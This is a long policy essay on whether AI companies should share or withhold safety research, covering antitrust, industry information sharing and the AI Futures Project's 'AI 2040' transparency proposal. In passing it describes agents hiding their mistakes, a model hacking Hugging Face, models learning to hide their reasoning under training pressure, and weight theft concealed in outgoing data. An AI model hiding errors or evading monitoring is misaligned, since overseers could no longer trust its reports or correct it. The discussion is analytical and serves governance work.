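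Another objection was that promises of restraint appeal mostly to people who are already worried. If they slow down and others don't, less cautious teams will build the most advanced systems. This objection applies to holding back capability research, but it applies less to a network whose members continue their safety research and only limit who sees it.

The network has practical problems too. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking each year, as assumed earlier, a network of 200 people would have an 87% chance of at least one leak a year. A researcher's promise also doesn't bind her employer. If she works at an AI company, the company probably owns her discoveries and can give them to the team training its next model. The network would also need promises from companies, which would be giving up something valuable.

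### Ways to share without spreading methods

| Arrangement | Who gets the research | How it limits the spread of methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Narrow topics and limits on use | Leaves out smaller developers and most outside researchers |
| Trusted intermediary | The public, or recipients it approves | Experts remove details of methods | Some safety findings are methods |
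| Publication review | The public, if the reviewers agree | Reviewers block or edit risky papers | A company's own reviewers may protect its image |
| Delayed release | The public, later | Rivals may catch up before publication | Other developers go without the safeguard in the meantime |
| Funding conditions | Whoever the funder chooses | The funder decides in advance what to restrict | Doesn't reach research that companies pay for |

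The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, already runs a sharing system. In March 2025 its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws in models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the shared information, including safety research, better safeguards and training data that fixes known safety gaps. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and improved safety protocols.

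The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but doesn't name any. Its three topics mainly concern problems, and *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the agreement doesn't appear to commit companies to share techniques for keeping a dangerous model under control. A reader of that essay wanted to know the Forum's budget, staffing and independence before trusting it, because some industry groups are powerful and others are little more than publicity.

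The Forum warns legislators not to let voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less with one another. This is a fair point, particularly about near misses, which the state laws mostly don't cover. A law could provide that sharing a warning doesn't by itself create a duty to report, while still requiring companies to tell the government about any event that meets the legal definition of an incident.

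A trusted intermediary, such as a government AI institute or a university, could reach more people than the Forum does. Suppose Larkspur discovers that its agents often hide their mistakes, and that a new training method makes them more honest. Under tiered disclosure, the intermediary could publish the finding and a test for the problem, and share the method confidentially with approved recipients. This works less well if the method also makes the agents much better at long tasks, because anyone who gets the method gets both improvements. A reader of the essay suspected that such overlap is common, since companies do a lot of research on supervising AI whose work people can't easily check, and that research also helps with capabilities. The intermediary would have to judge each method as a whole, as with training on human feedback.

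The outcome of publication review depends on who does it. According to the Financial Times, former DeepMind researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. The first concern may be a reason for caution, but the second isn't. Outside reviewers would find it harder to confuse the two if they had to give a written reason for each refusal.

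Companies release major models every few months, so a six-month embargo on safety research could leave a rival's next model without a safeguard that already exists. It would be better to share the safeguard with other developers in confidence immediately and publish it later, at least when the safeguard does little to advance capabilities.

Governments can set conditions on research they fund. US federal agencies already require papers from research they fund to be free to read. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies it, so an agency that wants a review for capability risks should say so before it awards the grant. But companies do most research on the strongest models with their own money, so a government would have to offer them something else, such as the tax breaks the essay suggests for publishing research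 that improves scores on independent safety tests.

### Should the law require sharing?

*On closed-door AI safety research* also considers a legal duty to publish safety research, perhaps with independent experts deciding what the duty covers. It acknowledges that companies might respond by relabeling their safety research or doing less of it. Suppose a project costs $6 million and would earn a company $10 million if only that company could use the result, but $5 million if competitors could use it too. A duty to publish would turn a $4 million profit into a $1 million loss.

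A narrower duty would cause less of this trouble. When a company finds a safety failure that probably affects other developers' models, the law could require it to warn those developers, or to tell a regulator who would warn them. Software security has a similar custom, in which the person who finds a flaw privately tells the company that can fix it, and often publishes the details after about 90 days. These warnings are mostly risk information, and a company rarely profits from being the only one to know about a shared flaw.

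### The competition-law problem

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by their effect on competition. AI developers are unlikely to break the law by exchanging jailbreaks. An agreement to hold back new models for three months is much riskier legally because it limits what the companies sell, and a safety motive may not be a valid defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

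Fear of antitrust law can also deter companies from cooperating in ways that are legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and that getting the agencies' opinion on a specific plan often takes months. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

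The companies may be exaggerating the legal problem. The Forum says its members have exchanged safety information while complying with antitrust law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that cooperation continued in September. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

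The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about listed AI risks, including weapons, loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. It would permit sharing but not require it. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce those risks. A recipient could use the information only for security and would need internal controls to limit other uses. These conditions are sensible for a warning about an attack but hard to apply to research that improves both safety and performance. A company that adopted such a technique would have trouble proving that better performance was an insubstantial part of its purpose.

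The bill would also exempt agreements to delay or limit AI development if the companies first notified the Justice Department. The bill would keep these notices secret, so the public might not learn of the agreements.

This part of the bill touches on the most heated dispute, which is whether AI developers should get an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the industry's request for one a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of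 setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Just Security points out that guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The article's writers helped to develop the new bill, so they are not neutral. In 2015, Congress passed a statute to protect the sharing of cybersecurity information, a year after the agencies had announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to it. Congress could do the same for AI safety information and leave agreements to slow AI development for a separate debate. That would meet most of the need for shared research without letting competitors decide together when to release their products.

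Publishing research requires no agreement with competitors, so it carries little antitrust risk. That risk falls mainly on private exchanges between rivals, which are also one of the best ways to share a safeguard without publishing the method behind it.

### When "too dangerous to publish" is an excuse

A company that calls a result too dangerous to publish also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders can't judge the danger without seeing the result. One useful test is whether the company uses the result to build stronger models itself, which members of Soares's network would promise not to do. A company that withholds an insight because it would speed up AI, then uses it to train its next model, is still speeding up its own AI development, even if it slows its rivals.

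A regulator could require each company to keep a confidential list of the safety research it has withheld as dangerous, with a reason for each item, and let outside experts read a random sample under a nondisclosure agreement. The essay on closed-door research proposes something similar, but its auditors would see all of a company's safety research, which would take more work than reading a sample. If a company had withheld 40 results and ten of them posed no real danger, experts who read ten at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those.

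## Publishing nearly all AI research: the proposal and the alternatives

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed requiring companies to publish nearly all of their AI research. Under such a rule, companies couldn't hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. The proposal goes much further than any law or bill described so far, because it would make public the algorithms, code and experiments that those laws let companies keep secret.

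The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about companies racing to automate AI research. Its new scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the advice as "slow everything down."

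The delay depends on Plan A, an agreement between the two countries. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. They would set a ceiling on what models may do and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s with models at about the level of the best human experts.

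Under the agreement, most improvement would come from using more chips, and governments would restrict new algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once people know it.

### Four options

Whatever companies publish, the group wants each government to be able to check the other without trusting it. It also wants model weights to be safe from foreign spies, and the public to keep its access to the best models. It considers four arrangements:

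| Option | What leaves the research data centers | Can the public examine the safety arguments? | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documentation | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and researchers going home | Only as far as the redactions allow | About 47% |
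| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | No | About 14% |
| Halting compute-intensive research | Nothing new to leave | Not needed | No new algorithms to leak |

In the first three, finished weights would also travel to separate data centers that serve customers.

Filtered transparency resembles the confidential arrangements in earlier sections. Researchers would work at a secure site alongside American and Chinese auditors, whose reports could be published with redactions. Algorithms would leak mainly because researchers can memorize them. Algorithmic security would prevent such leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to send information out. The auditors would then be almost the only check on the project, and outsiders would have no good way to check the auditors.

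The halt follows a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current AI applications. Inspectors could enforce a halt by checking what computers are doing, without publishing anyone's code.

The AI Futures Project recommends the first option.

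### How the information would flow

Total research transparency would separate the data centers that serve customers from those that do research. Ordinary users' conversations would not become public. AI companies would still own the research data centers, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure that everything happening there was recorded in one of two internal databases. A third database would be public.

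| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Weights, activations (the numbers a model computes while it works), some training data and some training settings | Nobody, including the company's own researchers |
| Internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning | People working inside the secure site |
| Public | A record of all information going into or out of the research centers | Everyone |

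Suppose a Larkspur researcher tests a new optimizer. The code and the instructions she gives her AI assistants would go into the internal database, and the new model's weights would go into the sealed one. A professor in Toronto could request the code, or have an AI search the internal records and write a report on similar experiments. He could also buy computing time inside the center and run his own test on Larkspur's half-trained model. Whatever he received would also go into the public database.

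Outgoing data could not exceed about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for space in an auction. The cap would hardly slow the spread of algorithms, because code is small. A 100-megabyte collection of code would take less than two minutes to send.

### Can the weights stay secret?

The cap is meant to stop a thief from sending out the weights, which are much larger than code. Alexander writes that stealing them over the network would take decades, which seems to assume that the thief could use only a small fraction of the connection. A cap of one megabyte a second allows about 31.5 terabytes a year, and a model with 5 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. A thief who controlled the whole connection could send the model in about two months, but would need 16 years if the weights were hidden in 1% of the traffic.

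The speed limit therefore works only if somebody checks the outgoing data. A thief could hide data in code or reports, and accomplices could then retrieve it from the public database. The faster connection that carries finished weights to the customer data centers also needs protection. Larger models would take longer to steal, but they would still need these safeguards.

Keeping a model's weights secret also doesn't stop others from reproducing its abilities. Customers could still distill the model, and a country with enough chips could use the published code to train a similar one. One reader of *AI 2040* worried that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. The plan's only safeguard against this for models that people have already downloaded is to limit which techniques anyone discovers.

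It is also unclear whether code is the best thing to show outsiders. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the group replied to a critic at Google DeepMind that people can audit training code much more easily than weights, which are still mostly uninterpretable. It added that open weights are easier to abuse than code, since removing a finished model's refusals takes far less computation than training a new model. A commenter disagreed about auditing, arguing that many interpretability techniques need only the weights. The group then conceded that most of the training data would be sealed, so outsiders could audit it fully only with the help of AI systems.

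That concession weakens one of the main benefits the group claims, that companies could no longer give a model secret loyalties. A company that wanted its chatbot to favor a political candidate could put the bias in the sealed data. Outsiders might still find the bias by experimenting on the model, but they would have to suspect it first.

### What the leak estimates mean

The leak percentages are rough guesses about how much a secret project could learn from legal research. They depend largely on how much future progress comes from ideas the public could see, such as better model designs, rather than from large datasets that stay sealed. This is why the estimate for total transparency is well below 100%. The group admits it lacks security expertise and has asked specialists for their own forecasts.

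If the guesses are about right, publishing almost everything leaks only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, because researchers would take so much knowledge home anyway. But the estimates don't cover when the leaks would happen. A secret project's staff could read a published algorithm the day it came out, while a researcher might take two years to pass it on.

The percentages also matter more when research moves quickly. The table below shows how much more efficient a secret project's training would become if it received the estimated share of legal progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. (A project that received half of a hundredfold improvement would become ten times as efficient.)

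| Improvement from legal research | Total transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1,000-fold | About 100-fold | About 26-fold | 2.6-fold |

If governments limit legal research to a tenfold improvement, publishing it would make a secret project about 1.6 times as efficient as it would be under filtered transparency. After a thousandfold improvement, the ratio is about four. The group relies on the ratio being smaller when research advances less, because its main protection against leaks is to limit how many new algorithms companies discover.

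### Bad regulation or secret projects

The group would accept the extra leakage because it thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Under the agreement, governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and whether a company's safety argument is sound. If the evidence stayed secret, a few officials would make these decisions, and the only experts who had seen the latest evidence would work for the regulated companies.

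Showing the evidence to academics and rival companies would help, since rivals will readily point out a competitor's recklessness. But rivals may also share a bias against rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone, even a graduate student, could find mistakes that the officials and companies missed. Judges and legislators could also tell whether a regulator was punishing a company for a real danger or because the president disliked its owner.

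Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, gave Lawfare an example in August. OpenAI was releasing details of its model's hack of Hugging Face a little at a time, so outside experts were still waiting for the basic facts. With full records, they could already have been debating the cause.

The group has tried to estimate the danger from secret projects. *Additional research for Plan A* and the comments on it discuss an estimate that China, if it began preparing a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's survey of responses, includes figures from the group's modeling. In that modeling, a secret project has about a 10% chance of matching the top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and the agreement has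 about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then.

These figures support the group's claim that secret projects are not the biggest problem, at least while the agreement lasts. But they also point to a danger other than bad regulation. If the agreement has an even chance of failing, what everyone knows and owns when it fails matters a great deal.

### Would sharing end the race?

According to the group, AI companies race to find better algorithms because those algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. If each company had to share its discoveries immediately, it would have much less reason to hurry.

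The group's example is "neuralese," in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read rather than in ordinary language. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps with safety, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does it first. Under total transparency, every company could see that its rivals weren't working on it, and any company that did work on it would have to share the results. Under filtered transparency, companies would again have a reason to work on neuralese, and one that had invested in it would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

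This is a good argument, but it probably overstates the effect. The same reader who worried about open-weight models pointed out that the inventor can still use a discovery first. If rivals take three months to adopt each new method, a company that keeps inventing can stay three months ahead. Companies would also have more reason to compete over whatever stays secret, especially training data.

In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the group accepts that sharing would greatly reduce the commercial reward for new algorithms, and calls this "a feature, not a bug." But companies might then do less of the safety work that customers pay for, as they might under a legal duty to publish safety research, and governments or charities might have to fund more of it. Sharing would also let many more researchers study the best models, which the group expects to speed up safety research.

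Sharing would not necessarily make the remaining race safer, either. In the formal race models described earlier, rivals often took the least care when they were close together and knew it. Total transparency would put companies in that position, so the enforced ceiling on capabilities would have to keep them careful.

### Without the international limit

Total transparency would be much harder to defend without that ceiling. The leading companies could immediately use each other's methods, which would move the frontier forward, as in the earlier example of two equal companies. If only American companies had to publish, Chinese developers could use everything those companies published while choosing what to share themselves.

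Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that an agreement that fails after several years could leave the world worse off than no agreement. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. Companies could keep researching algorithms that the governments had banned from use, and would have to publish them. Anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use all the published algorithms.

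The stock of chips would grow too. Davidson calculates that the plan increases computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He cites the group's estimate that ten times the computing power would speed up a runaway burst of AI research about fivefold. A burst that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that the speedup was closer to threefold. With that figure, the burst would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, which is still far too fast for a legislature to respond.

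The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction." Each country would put its new data centers where the other could destroy them, so that both would lose most of their AI if either broke the agreement. Davidson doubts that either country would detect cheating fast enough, or go through with the destruction if it did. By then the economy would depend on those data centers, and the cheating country might already have copied its model weights elsewhere.

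Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall but leans toward starting with the opposite approach, freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the agreement failed. But algorithms spread more easily than chips, so his version would need more secrecy about research, which he acknowledges is a drawback.

Total transparency therefore seems to depend on the agreement more than the reverse. In reply to a commenter, the group said that the wider plan could also work with filtered transparency.

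### Would researchers avoid bad news?

The group concedes that total transparency could encourage "safety theater." A test that catches a model lying would make its developer look bad, and the developer couldn't restrict the result to a few auditors. Managers might therefore prefer research that produces reassuring results.

Outsiders could limit this problem by running the embarrassing tests themselves. Anyone could see from the logs which tests Larkspur had skipped, and a university could buy an afternoon of computing time to run one. But Larkspur's own researchers would still know best where to look. If they shared their worries only in private conversation, the public record would include every experiment but not the reasons for the most important ones.

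### Would companies and governments accept it?

The leading AI companies would lose their most valuable secrets, and the US government would give up part of its lead over China, so the group expects both to object. But Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, praised the push for more transparency and wider access, according to Mowshowitz (2026), though he didn't agree with everything in the plan.

Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition that, by his account, 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after the plan came out. It called for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally, and he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. The petition is some evidence that a slowdown is becoming acceptable, but little evidence that publishing algorithms is, because a company can favor slowing everyone down and still want to protect its secrets.

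China's government might not want the agreement either. The group thinks it would, because China is losing the race and would be better off with a tie. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn is less sure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by 1a3orn, puts China about eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. A confident country might not believe that an eight-month lag will be decisive.

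1a3orn welcomes public knowledge of how companies train their models, but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. Publication would inform everyone of the discovery but wouldn't settle which regulators were right. Kokotajlo replied that he would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even his loose version improves on the present. That may be true, but a government would probably want to know the procedure before it let a rival hold its data centers hostage.

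Kokotajlo now partly regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the two countries reach an agreement. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should probably come first, because it is easier to pass and could make an international agreement more likely.

### Cotra's fallback

Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss record, supports total transparency in principle. After months of negotiating questions and redactions with AI companies for METR's Frontier Risk Report, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that full access would make the job radically simpler. For example, METR couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. A friend compared the work to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

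Cotra's argument is partly about enforcement. Many companies have said they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on a model's written reasoning, because a model under such pressure may learn to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing. Nobody has defined "too much," so an auditor with a checklist would struggle to enforce the promise. If researchers at rival companies could see the training, they could object as soon as someone broke the spirit of the promise. That would be an advantage over the safety frameworks in current law, whose vague wording has already caused one dispute.

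But Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" and expects that a more limited system of outside auditing will probably have to suffice. Cotra especially favors embedded assessments and thinks they could achieve a lot. METR, Cotra's employer, does this work and so has an interest in the fallback, though Cotra argues in the post that it is second best.

Embedded assessors could provide some of the benefits of publication, but they can't ask thousands of outsiders to look for things the assessors missed. Publishing more of the assessors' evidence after a delay would help, and it wouldn't require an agreement with China.

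### The case for guarding algorithms

Some people who also expect superintelligence to arrive soon draw the opposite conclusion, that algorithms should be national secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs," part of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would decide military competition between countries, and that AI companies were protecting their work no better than an ordinary technology startup does. Even if stolen weights from an old model might not matter much, companies would have to start guarding their algorithms early, because they develop the algorithms for a powerful model years before they finish training it.

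*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. It covers the security of staff, software, hardware and buildings, because a spy needs only one weak point.

If secret algorithms let a country do ten times as much with each chip, they are worth as much as a tenfold lead in chips, so publishing them would undo much of the effect of export controls. Davidson likes Plan A but shares some of this worry. He fears that if the agreement failed after China had caught up on algorithms and nearly caught up on chips, China could win the race that followed and a single dictator could end up ruling the world.

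*Against Aschenbrenner* replies that treating AI as a contest between nations makes a dangerous race more likely. It argues that countries have often failed to deal with threats to all of humanity because they put national defense first. This is probably partly right, because a Chinese official who reads that America wants a decisive military advantage has a good reason to speed up China's own work. But foreign governments would try to steal valuable algorithms whatever Americans called the contest, so the reply supports negotiating more strongly than it supports leaving those algorithms unprotected in the meantime.

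A more practical objection is that the secrecy may not work. If the leak estimates are right, even a site where auditors read everything that goes out would leak nearly half of its algorithmic progress, mostly through what people remember. Reducing that to 14% would require confining researchers to the site for years, which few of the best would accept. If secrecy fails, foreign intelligence agencies will know how the most powerful models work while American voters and most of Congress still don't.

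Until there is an enforceable limit on AI development, keeping the most important algorithms secret still seems better than publishing them, because even imperfect secrecy can slow a competitor down. This is not a reason to keep information about risks secret.
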